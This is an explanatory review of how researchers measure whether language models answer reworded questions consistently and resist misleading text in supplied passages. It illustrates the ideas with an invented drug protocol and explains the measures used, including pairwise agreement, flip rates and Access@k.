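# Testing whether language models use supplied domain knowledge consistently: reworded questions and adversarial inputs

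## A question, a supplied passage and an answer: what the tests examine

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. People increasingly use such models to answer questions from a particular document, such as a statute, a clinical guideline or a product manual. They give the model the question and all or part of the document, called the *supplied passage*, and the model writes an answer.

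Researchers test whether a model uses the supplied passage reliably in two main ways. One is to reword the question without changing its meaning and check whether the answer stays the same. The other is to add misleading, irrelevant or false text to the input and check whether the model still answers as a careful reader would.

These tests matter in practice because two people with the same problem rarely phrase it the same way. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (Hamman, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service assistant that gives different instructions to a customer who asks how to close a savings account and another who asks what steps to take to shut one down. In healthcare, finance or law, such a difference can mislead people or create legal liability. It is also hard to notice, since each person normally sees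 only one answer.

### What the model receives and returns

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the input, the tokens already written and the model's parameters. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) writes this as y = M(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output, M the model and θ its parameters. Many systems also pick tokens partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the input is identical.

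*Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state without a supplied passage. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes it as knowledge encoded in the model's weights, and notes that it can be incomplete or out of date and is expensive to correct by retraining. A supplied passage is part of the input, so a person can read and replace it. A hospital that lowers a dose limit, for example, only has to edit one document. Song and colleagues point out that the answer then depends on the quality of the documents and of the search through them, and that the passage has to fit within the model's maximum input length.

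Contextual knowledge, which comes from the passage, and parametric knowledge, which comes from training, are easy to tell apart before the model answers but much harder to tell apart afterwards. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) defines contextual knowledge behaviourally, as whatever in the output follows from the input text, and counts everything else as parametric. Testers can count statements this way, but the definition sorts them by content rather than by origin. A fact that appears in both the passage and the training data counts as contextual even if the model would have produced it without the passage, and anything the model makes up counts as parametric.

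### Three ways of putting the question

In a *closed-book* test, the model gets only the question. This works as a control for questions about a document the model has never seen. If the model answers a question correctly without the document, that question cannot be used to test whether the model uses the document when it is supplied.

In the second set-up, a person chooses the passage and supplies it with the question. The tester knows that the passage contains the answer, so a wrong answer cannot be due to a failed search.

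The third set-up is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a *retriever* searches a collection for passages and a language model, the *reader*, uses them to answer the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their retriever turned the question and every chunk into lists of numbers and picked the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. The reader then received the question joined to the retrieved text. Song and colleagues write this as y = M(x, R(x, K); θ), where K is the collection and R the retriever. The question x appears twice, so rewording it can change which passages the retriever finds as well as how the reader responds to them.

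A model's success in one set-up is a poor guide to its success in another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on closed-book questions, on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, and on questions that required a search tool. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% closed-book and 36.2% with a supplied document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. A model with better recall can therefore be much worse at keeping to a supplied text. These scores do not measure how much a document helps, because each part of the leaderboard has its own questions.

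### An invented drug protocol

A small made-up case helps to keep the different tests apart. Suppose a hospital has a protocol for a fictional drug, torvexine:

> The maximum daily dose of torvexine for adults is 40 mg. For adults with an eGFR below 30, the maximum daily dose is 20 mg.

The eGFR estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute, and a low value means poor kidney function. The table gives a nurse's question about a patient with an eGFR of 25 and four variations on that question.

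| Version | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The protocol, and "What is the maximum daily dose of torvexine for an adult with an eGFR of 25?" | 20 mg |
| Paraphrase | The protocol, and "An adult patient's eGFR is 25. How much torvexine can this patient have per day at most?" | 20 mg |
| Near-paraphrase | The protocol, and "What is the maximum daily dose of torvexine for an adult?" | 40 mg, or 20 mg if the eGFR is below 30 |
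| Distractor | The original question, and the protocol with an extra sentence: "The maximum daily dose of caldrenone for an adult with an eGFR of 25 is 60 mg." | 20 mg |
| Altered protocol | The original question, and the protocol with 10 mg in place of 20 mg | 10 mg |

The near-paraphrase drops the kidney condition, which makes it a different question, even though it looks like a harmless shortening. The distractor is true of the imaginary hospital but has nothing to do with torvexine.

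Since torvexine does not exist, no model can have learned its dose limits in training. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach on a larger scale. Experts invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real documents, and collected specialist texts that training data would barely cover. When the researchers removed the supplied text, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks. The closed-book control is still worth running with fictional subjects, because a model can guess correctly. Doses tend to be round numbers, for example, so a model without the protocol might still answer "20 mg".

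### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and context-following

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. *Consistency* is how much a model's answers agree when the inputs call for the same answer, whether or not the answers are right; researchers calculate it in several ways. *Robustness* means still behaving correctly when the input changes in a way that should not matter. *Context-following* means giving the answer that the supplied passage states. People confuse these properties because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

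A model that answers "40 mg" to the nurse's question, to the paraphrase and to ten more paraphrases is consistent but wrong every time, and the patient gets twice the permitted dose. The model is not robust either, because it had no correct behaviour to keep. The number 40 does come from the protocol, so the model may well have drawn on the passage and missed the clause that applies. Dou and colleagues distinguish between ignoring supplied text and misapplying it when they sort the failures on their benchmark. For each of the ten models they tested, more than half of the failed solutions ignored something in the supplied text, and at least 60% misapplied something in it (one solution can do both). The tasks were far harder than reading two sentences about a drug, and the models date from around the start of 2026. The stronger models' failures involved ignored text somewhat less often than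 the weaker models' failures did, but misapplied text about as often.

Models can also be consistently wrong when no passage is supplied. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four question sets and found that their closed-book knowledge was more often consistent, "whether correct or wrong", than conflicting. Adding a supporting passage made consistent correct answers more common for every model on every set, although in some cases it led a model to guess.

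The opposite case is a model that answers "20 mg" to the original question and "40 mg" to the paraphrase. It would get full marks on a test that used only the original wording. Hamman and colleagues argue that consistency and accuracy tend to rise together for short factual answers, but not for long open-ended ones. For example, two replies about managing a patient on torvexine could both be correct and still recommend different things.

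A model that already knows a fact may ignore the passage and answer from memory. The fictional drug cannot illustrate this failure, so suppose the hospital also supplies its page on paracetamol, which sets the familiar adult limit of 4 g a day. If the model answers "4 g" to every paraphrase, with or without distractors, it is accurate, consistent and robust by the definitions above. It also counts as context-following because its answer matches the passage, even if it did not use the passage.

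An altered passage can expose this. If the page now gives 3 g and the model still answers "4 g", the passage did not determine the answer. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) applies this reasoning to ATLAS, a RAG model. When the researchers insert a false answer, "Milan", into the retrieved text and the model answers "Milan", it has relied on the text and not on its parameters. The altered paracetamol page is a *conflicting passage*, one that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The altered torvexine protocol does not contradict any parametric knowledge, so it tests only whether the answer changes when the text changes.

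Evidence suggests that models often answer correctly from memory. On one standard question set, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those documents may have held useful clues, so memory may not explain the whole figure. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that cite documents for their statements. A citation can be correct, because the document supports the statement, even if the model produced the statement from memory and attached the document afterwards. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were to documents the model had not actually relied on.

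Whether a model should follow the passage depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) distinguishes tasks where the model must answer only from the passage, tasks where it must answer only from parametric knowledge because the passage is a distraction, and tasks where it must report both. A hospital that supplies its own protocol presumably wants the model to give that protocol's limit, even if every textbook gives a higher one, whereas a fact-checker who supplies a dubious web page does not want the model to accept the page's claims. A context-following score means little until the tester has decided which of these situations the test represents.

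### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, named two faults in how models respond to changed inputs. *Oversensitivity* is changing an answer when the meaning of the input has not changed. *Overstability*, which some researchers call undersensitivity, is failing to register a difference that does change the meaning.

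Paraphrased questions test for oversensitivity, which is when a model changes its answer even though the question means the same thing. In *DuReader_robust*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave BERT, an early language model, a Chinese passage saying that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. BERT correctly chose opaque amber when asked which is more expensive, but chose clear amber when asked which has the higher price. Recent models are more consistent, though studies disagree about how consistent they are. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that the stronger models cope well with surface changes that preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes still lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, and that commercial frontier models were similarly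 susceptible.

To detect overstability, the tester has to change the meaning of the question, as the near-paraphrase does, or of the passage, as the altered protocol does. If the model still answers "20 mg" without qualification, it has missed the change. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for such cases. Given a passage about a captured fort, BERT answered that Fort Caroline was renamed San Mateo, with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability. By swapping names alone, they got this result on more than half of the questions. In a sample of the successful swaps checked by hand, 84% were valid, so the true rate is somewhat lower. Most of the invalid questions were ungrammatical or incoherent, or still had the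 same answer.

If the distractor makes a model switch its answer from 20 mg to 60 mg, Jia and Liang class the error as overstability, because the model has failed to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Here, the model has treated caldrenone as if it were torvexine. The error looks like oversensitivity because the model changed its answer while the correct answer stayed at 20 mg.

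A model can pass a test for one fault because it has the other. For example, a model that replied "20 mg" to everything would pass every paraphrase test on the nurse's question. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, therefore used both kinds of edit, which they called Should-Not-Change and Should-Change. One of their systems, in which two programs converse to find an entry that their databases share, seemed very robust. Further tests, including one that replaced the programs' messages with random words but kept the names, showed that the system used nothing in the messages except the names.

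Some changes to a question make it unanswerable from the supplied passage. If the nurse asks for the torvexine limit for a child and the protocol doesn't give one, the model should say so. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* treats this kind of refusal as one of two requirements for reliability, along with stable answers to reworded questions. Accuracy on answerable questions doesn't measure whether a model refuses when it should.

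## Measuring whether answers change when a question is reworded

There are several ways to measure how consistently a model answers reworded questions, and the same answers can look stable on one measure and erratic on another. Most of the studies below are closed-book or use self-contained maths problems, so their results concern what models know or can work out, not how they read a supplied passage. The measures work the same way when a passage is supplied.

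### Agreement between pairs of answers

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) presented an early measure in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a television series. A consistent model should give the same answer for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They tested BERT and other models of its generation, which could choose only among plausible candidates, such as the names of networks.

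If a fact has n wordings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings, and the measure is the share of pairs that get the same answer:

pairwise agreement = (pairs with the same answer) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a model completes three of five wordings with "NBC" and the other two with "ABC". Three pairs agree on NBC and one on ABC, so four of the ten pairs agree and the score is 0.4.

The larger version of BERT scored 61.1% on this measure. It was right on 48.1% of facts when the researchers used one standard pattern, but on only 29.5% when they required a correct answer to every pattern. For comparison, they scored a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, whatever the subject. Its answers agreed 100% of the time, and 23.1% of them were correct.

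### Counting correct answers across wordings

Later studies often let models answer in their own words, which makes it harder to decide whether two answers are the same. Many studies mark each answer correct or incorrect and then compare the marks. For example, suppose a test has four questions with five wordings each, and a model correctly answers every wording of the first two questions, three wordings of the third and none of the fourth. In the formulas below, m is the number of wordings of a question and c is the number answered correctly.

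| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Mean of c/m | (5 + 5 + 3 + 0)/20 = 0.65 |
| At-least-one accuracy | Share of questions with c ≥ 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| All-wordings accuracy | Share of questions with c = m | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Reliability gap | At-least-one minus all-wordings accuracy | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Share with more than one outcome | Share of questions whose marks are not all the same | 1/4 = 0.25 |
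| Agreement on correctness | Mean share of pairs with the same mark | (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.85 |

The third question is the only one with both correct and incorrect answers. Its three correct answers form three agreeing pairs and its two incorrect answers form one, which again gives 4 out of 10. The fourth question gets the maximum agreement score because the model is wrong every time.

When the only outcomes are correct and incorrect, the reliability gap equals the share of questions with more than one outcome. If there is a third outcome, such as declining to answer, that share can be larger than the gap, because a model may alternate between a wrong answer and no answer.

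The gap between at-least-one accuracy and all-wordings accuracy also depends on how many wordings the tester uses. Each extra wording gives the model another chance to answer correctly and another chance to fail, so adding wordings can raise the first measure and lower the second, but never the reverse. Studies that use different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable on either measure.

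To calculate a *flip rate*, the tester treats one wording of each question as the original. One common version takes the questions the model answered correctly in the original wording and counts how many it gets wrong in most wordings. A second version counts the questions it answered wrongly in the original wording but gets right in most wordings. The *mismatch rate* is the share of all questions where the model's mark on the original wording differs from the mark it gets on most wordings.

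These figures can depend heavily on which wording is the original, even when the model's behaviour is identical. If the original wording of the third question is one of the three that the model got right, accuracy on the original wordings is 0.75 and the mismatch rate is zero. If it is one of the other two, accuracy is 0.50 and the mismatch rate is 0.25.

### How accuracy limits consistency

A model that is nearly always right cannot be very inconsistent, because it makes too few errors. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) works out the relationship between accuracy and consistency. It defines *paraphrastic consistency* (PC) as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong.

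Let a be the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly. The chance that two randomly chosen wordings are both correct is a², and the chance that both are incorrect is (1 − a)². Averaging over all questions gives

PC = mean of [a² + (1 − a)²] = 1 − 2 × mean of [a(1 − a)]

Now let A be the model's overall accuracy, which is the mean of a. The mean of a² equals A² plus the variance of a across questions, which can be written V. Substituting this into the formula gives

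PC = 1 − 2A(1 − A) + 2V

A variance is never negative, so PC cannot fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A). It equals that minimum when every question has the same accuracy, and it reaches 1 when the model gets each question either right in every wording or wrong in every wording.

The minimum PC for a model with 80% accuracy is 0.68. Such a model might answer four of every five wordings of every question correctly, in which case all of its errors depend on the wording. Or it might answer 80% of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest incorrectly in every wording, in which case none of its errors do. At 95% accuracy the minimum is 0.905, so a PC of 0.91 would be close to the worst possible result for that model but a good result for a model with 50% accuracy.

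In the four-question example, the minimum is 0.545 and the formula gives a PC of 0.88. This is slightly higher than the 0.85 in the table because the formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice, and a wording always agrees with itself.

Srikanth and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording rather than from some questions being harder than others. The share due to wording is the mean of a(1 − a) divided by A(1 − A). In the example, that is 0.06/0.2275, or about 26%. They applied their measure to 7,782 human-written paraphrases of commonsense reasoning problems. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, greatly increased consistency, while later training on the specific task did not. Every model they tested still had room to improve.

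All of these calculations use marks, which don't show whether wrong answers differ from each other, though a user would notice. Suppose the fourth question in the example is the nurse's question about torvexine, where the right answer is 20 mg. A model that answers "40 mg" to three wordings and "10 mg" to two is wrong every time, so its agreement on correctness is 1, but its agreement on the dose is only 0.4. Given the same marks, agreement between answers across the four questions could be anywhere from 0.575, if every wrong answer is different, to 0.85, if the wrong answers to each question are all the same.

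### Steady averages and changing answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences between these measures in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models, from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters removed those that were nearly identical to the original or seemed to change its meaning. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token at each step instead of picking partly at random.

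Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Individual answers changed much more often, as these results for TruthfulQA show.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate | At-least-one accuracy | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
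| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 13.7% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 16.4% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 19.0% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

The averages stay steady because gains and losses mostly cancel out. When the researchers took the majority answer across wordings, GPT-4.1 missed 5.8% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, or about 4.4% of all questions. It correctly answered 13.5% of those it had originally missed, or about 3.2% of all questions. Its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, although the outcome changed for more than 7% of the questions.

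On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, the markers used a third category for questions the model did not attempt, so some mismatches are changes between a wrong answer and no answer. Judging from the published flip rates, these make up about half of the 23.1% mismatch rate for Qwen-3 1.7B. On the maths problems, every mismatch is a change between right and wrong. The highest rate on those problems was 23.3%, for the smallest model on MATH-500. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on GSM8K.

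Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers themselves. When Llama-3 8B answered two randomly chosen wordings of a MATH-500 problem, one answer was correct and the other wrong 11% of the time, but the numbers differed 45% of the time. Most of these changes were from one wrong answer to another. The gap was small for GPT-4.1 (3% and 5%) because it gave few wrong answers.

Models were generally more consistent when they were larger or wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen-3 8B answered every wording correctly for 61.5% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 31.9%, though the two figures cover different numbers of questions. But on SimpleQA, the same model's mismatch rate rose from 16.3% to 20.2% with reasoning on, perhaps because reasoning does little to help recall an obscure fact.

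The reliability gap is easiest to judge on the two factual benchmarks, because the paper gives two incompatible figures for GPT-4.1's all-wordings accuracy on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%.

### Whether one correct answer shows knowledge

Faghih and colleagues interpret at-least-one accuracy as an estimate of *latent knowledge*, meaning what a model knows but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that lucky guesses are rare when a model must answer in its own words. A model that knows nothing about France is unlikely to name Paris as its capital, since there are thousands of cities to choose from.

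How far this holds depends on the number of plausible answers. If a guesser has a chance g of being right on each of k independent tries, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. With four options and five wordings, this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. A program that picks options at random would therefore appear to have latent knowledge of about three quarters of a multiple-choice exam, although it would get all five wordings right on only about one question in a thousand.

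Free-form answers lower the chance of a lucky guess, but some free-form questions have few plausible answers. The torvexine protocol, for example, contains only two doses, so a model that chose between them at random for each of five wordings would give the correct dose at least once 97% of the time. These calculations assume independent guesses, but a model's answers to similar wordings are usually related, so the real effect of guessing would be smaller.

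The results give some idea of how much luck contributes. On SimpleQA, the smallest Qwen model with reasoning turned on gave wrong answers to more than half of the wordings, so it was guessing freely, yet it answered at least one wording correctly for only 1.2% of the questions. Luck is clearly rare on that benchmark, so GPT-4.1's rise from 38.3% on the original wording to 49.2% on at least one wording is reasonable evidence that it retrieves some facts only sometimes. On TruthfulQA, the same small Qwen model without reasoning rose from 20.4% to 43.1%. Many of those questions depend on whether a popular belief is true, so a model that alternates between accepting and denying the belief will often be right at least once by chance.

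Even on SimpleQA, a model that has narrowed a date down to three years and picks a different one each time will often be right at least once, though it arguably doesn't know the answer. Elazar and colleagues used the same measure more cautiously. When BERT-type models got a fact wrong in every pattern, they took this as evidence that the models had not stored it. Repeated failure is better evidence that a model lacks a fact than a single success is that it knows one, although another wording might still produce the right answer.

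If models have knowledge that some wordings fail to bring out, rewording the question might help. Faghih and colleagues tested *self-paraphrasing*, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then answers with all of them in view. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave slightly more correct answers (0.6 to 3.1 percentage points), but the same six also gave more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. It answered a smaller share of the questions it attempted correctly than before. GPT-4.1 did better, with 2.4 points more correct answers and 0.2 points more wrong ones. GPT-4o, the seventh model, gave fewer of both.

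For most of these models, then, self-paraphrasing mainly reduced how often they declined to answer. That may be fine for a quiz, but in a hospital "I don't know" is safer than a wrong dose. The experiment also measured only how many answers were correct, not whether differently worded questions got more similar answers.

### Random variation between runs

A model can also give different answers to two wordings simply because many systems pick tokens partly at random. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which tests how models behave in risky situations, defines *sampling stability* as how similar a model's choices are when the same prompt is run repeatedly, and *perturbation stability* as how similar they are when irrelevant details change.

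Random variation alone can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly however it is worded. Two answers will get different marks with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. A tester who sampled only one answer per wording could easily mistake this disagreement for sensitivity to wording.

The remedy is to sample each wording several times and compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement within each wording. If the chance of a correct answer is p for one wording and q for another, the probability that two answers to different wordings include one correct and one wrong is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For two answers to the same wording, it is 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves (p − q)², the extra disagreement due to wording, which is zero when both wordings have the same chance of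 a correct answer.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran this comparison in a follow-up study. Four models answered questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, with each question worded seven ways and each wording sampled five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeated samples of one wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

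For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 6.6% of the time, and answers to different wordings disagreed 17.2% of the time. More than a third of the disagreement between wordings would therefore have occurred without rewording. Rewording accounts for the remaining 10.6 points. By the formula above, this corresponds to a typical difference between wordings of about 33 percentage points in the chance of success (the square root of 0.106). This figure is an average over all questions, and the difference is probably much larger for some and close to zero for others.

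Having a model always choose the most probable token removes most of the randomness but not all of it. Small differences in how the computer carries out the calculation can still change a token, and every later token depends on it. When Faghih and colleagues ran four models twice on GSM8K with this setting, 1.2% to 2.3% of the marks changed. Each problem had about seven wordings, so the number of wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems. Reporting all-wordings accuracy to a fraction of a percentage point is therefore too precise, even with this setting.

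The follow-up also deals with the problem that at-least-one and all-wordings accuracy depend on the number of wordings. It fixes a number k and estimates the chance that a model succeeds on at least one of k wordings, called Access@k, and the chance that it succeeds on all k, called Reliable@k:

Access@k = mean of [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ]

Reliable@k = mean of [aᵏ]

Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accuracy, so if accuracy is fixed, raising one lowers the other by the same amount. In the four-question example, counting pairs of different wordings gives an Access@2 of 0.725 and a Reliable@2 of 0.575, which add up to 1.30.

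The choice between Access@k and Reliable@k depends on what happens to a wrong answer. Access@k is more useful for a programmer whose code must pass automatic checks, because the programmer can try again after a failure. A nurse who asks about a dose once and has no way to notice an error needs a model with a high Reliable@k.

### Why rankings can hold while scores fall

Benchmark leaderboards normally use one wording of each question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether rewording changes the rankings. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave them to 34 models, keeping the answer options in the same order. The rankings stayed relatively stable, but the models' scores fell significantly.

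The stable ranking offers limited reassurance because the models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%, and a fall of a few points cannot reorder models that are so far apart. The six weakest models also had nearly identical scores on each benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if each of them chose the same option number every time, which would also make their answers perfectly consistent.

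Rewording matters more when the models being compared have similar scores, as they usually do when people are choosing a model. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. The largest reversal was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy, but Llama-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

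Scores based on a single wording of each question can also be misleading about a model's progress. Turning on reasoning in six Qwen-3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Testing several wordings doesn't have to take more model calls, because researchers can use fewer questions. On five of six benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues estimated average accuracy about as precisely by asking half of the questions in two wordings each as by asking all of them in one. The exception was MATH-500, where they had only 106 problems.

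### Familiar wording as an explanation

One possible reason scores fall on paraphrases is that models saw the original questions during training. Public benchmarks appear on many websites, and a model that has partly memorised a question may do better on that exact wording than on a new one.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, argue that accuracy on MMLU falls as the wording of questions moves away from text the models were trained on. They gave 100 questions to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original wording, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described a key person or thing instead of naming it. In a separate sample of 513 MMLU questions, they found 13.8% on the web together with their answers.

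The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers deliberately used different questions in the two experiments, so they did not check whether the questions most affected by rewording were the ones available online. The results by subject also fit the explanation poorly. Science and technical subjects had the highest share of questions found online, but the largest falls, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics. With about 17 questions per subject, a fall of that size is three or four questions for each model.

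Two of the six models also did better on the paraphrases. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points, possibly because it wrote them. The indirect descriptions also require the model to work out what is being described before it can answer. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points for the indirect descriptions, which does not match the 7.0 points in the main results.

The other studies give mixed evidence. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorising the original would not explain. On GSM8K, however, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Familiarity with the original wording could cause such a consistent drop, but so could paraphrases that accidentally change the maths problem, and human checkers agreed with the automatic filter least often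 on GSM8K.

### Consistency in the strongest current models

Recent models make far fewer errors on easy questions, but they still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers ran them repeatedly, so the test covers both random variation and changes to the prompt.

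The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and the versions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five models succeeded at least once on every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 points for the least reliable.

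Part of this fall would occur even if the model had no special weakness to rewording. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 88.5% of the time. The drop still matters to a user who needs every answer to be right.

The test also differs from a paraphrase test in ways that affect how far its results apply to written questions. Faisal reports that the versions in a family can differ in their objects or layout as well as their wording, and some changes to objects or layout change the correct answer. The researchers kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five recent models had failed in four tries, which makes the set harder than a random selection of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the same models are probably more consistent on text than the overall figure suggests.

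## Deciding whether two wordings ask the same question

A flip counts against a model only if the two wordings have the same correct answer. If a rewording accidentally changes the correct answer, the model should change its answer too, and a tester who misses the difference will record an error the model did not make. The reliability of flip rates, pairwise agreement and all-wordings accuracy therefore depends on how well the paraphrases preserve the original question.

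### What equivalence requires

Two questions are equivalent if they ask for the same information, under the same conditions and with the same presuppositions. A presupposition is something a question assumes, as "When did the ward close?" assumes that the ward has closed. The table applies these requirements to the nurse's question, "What is the maximum daily dose of torvexine for an adult with an eGFR of 25?"

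| Reworded question | What has changed | Answer under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| "How much torvexine can an adult with an eGFR of 25 take per day at most?" | Only the wording | 20 mg |
| "What is the usual daily dose of torvexine for an adult with an eGFR of 25?" | The information sought | The protocol gives only maximum doses |
| "What is the maximum daily dose of torvexine for an adult with a creatinine clearance of 25?" | A condition | The protocol sets its lower limit by eGFR, so it does not settle the question |
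| "How far above 20 mg a day can an adult with an eGFR of 25 go on torvexine?" | A presupposition | No higher, since 20 mg is the limit |

The question about creatinine clearance is the easiest to mistake for a paraphrase. Creatinine clearance and eGFR are both measures of kidney function, but clinicians usually calculate them with different formulas, and for the same patient one can be above 30 and the other below. A tester who accepted the swap would reward a model for answering "20 mg" to both questions and penalise one that pointed out the difference. Legal terms cause the same problem when a statute defines a word more narrowly than its everyday synonym.

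Dropping an exception changes the question, as dropping the kidney condition did in the near-paraphrase. A model might answer "40 mg" to "What is the maximum daily dose for adults, except those with an eGFR below 30?" If the exception is then removed, the model is right to change its answer and give the limits for both groups.

Two questions can also have the same answer without being equivalent. Changing the patient's eGFR from 25 to 28 leaves the answer at 20 mg, but only because the protocol's threshold is 30. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 27, the two questions would have different answers. A true paraphrase has the same answer as the original under any version of the protocol, so a tester can keep using it after altering the passage.

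Some rewordings keep the answer but make the question easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine-written paraphrases. In one of the original maths problems, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two. The paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to subtract. Paraphrases rarely changed the meaning, but six stopped mid-sentence.

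### Checking paraphrases step by step

For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues ran their paraphrases through several automatic checks and then had people judge a sample. They generated the paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini. Some prompts included a tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, and others specified a tone, such as formal or casual. The tips add variety but can introduce errors. Given a tip to substitute synonyms, the model could replace "eGFR" with "creatinine clearance", and given a tip to shorten the sentence, it could drop an exception.

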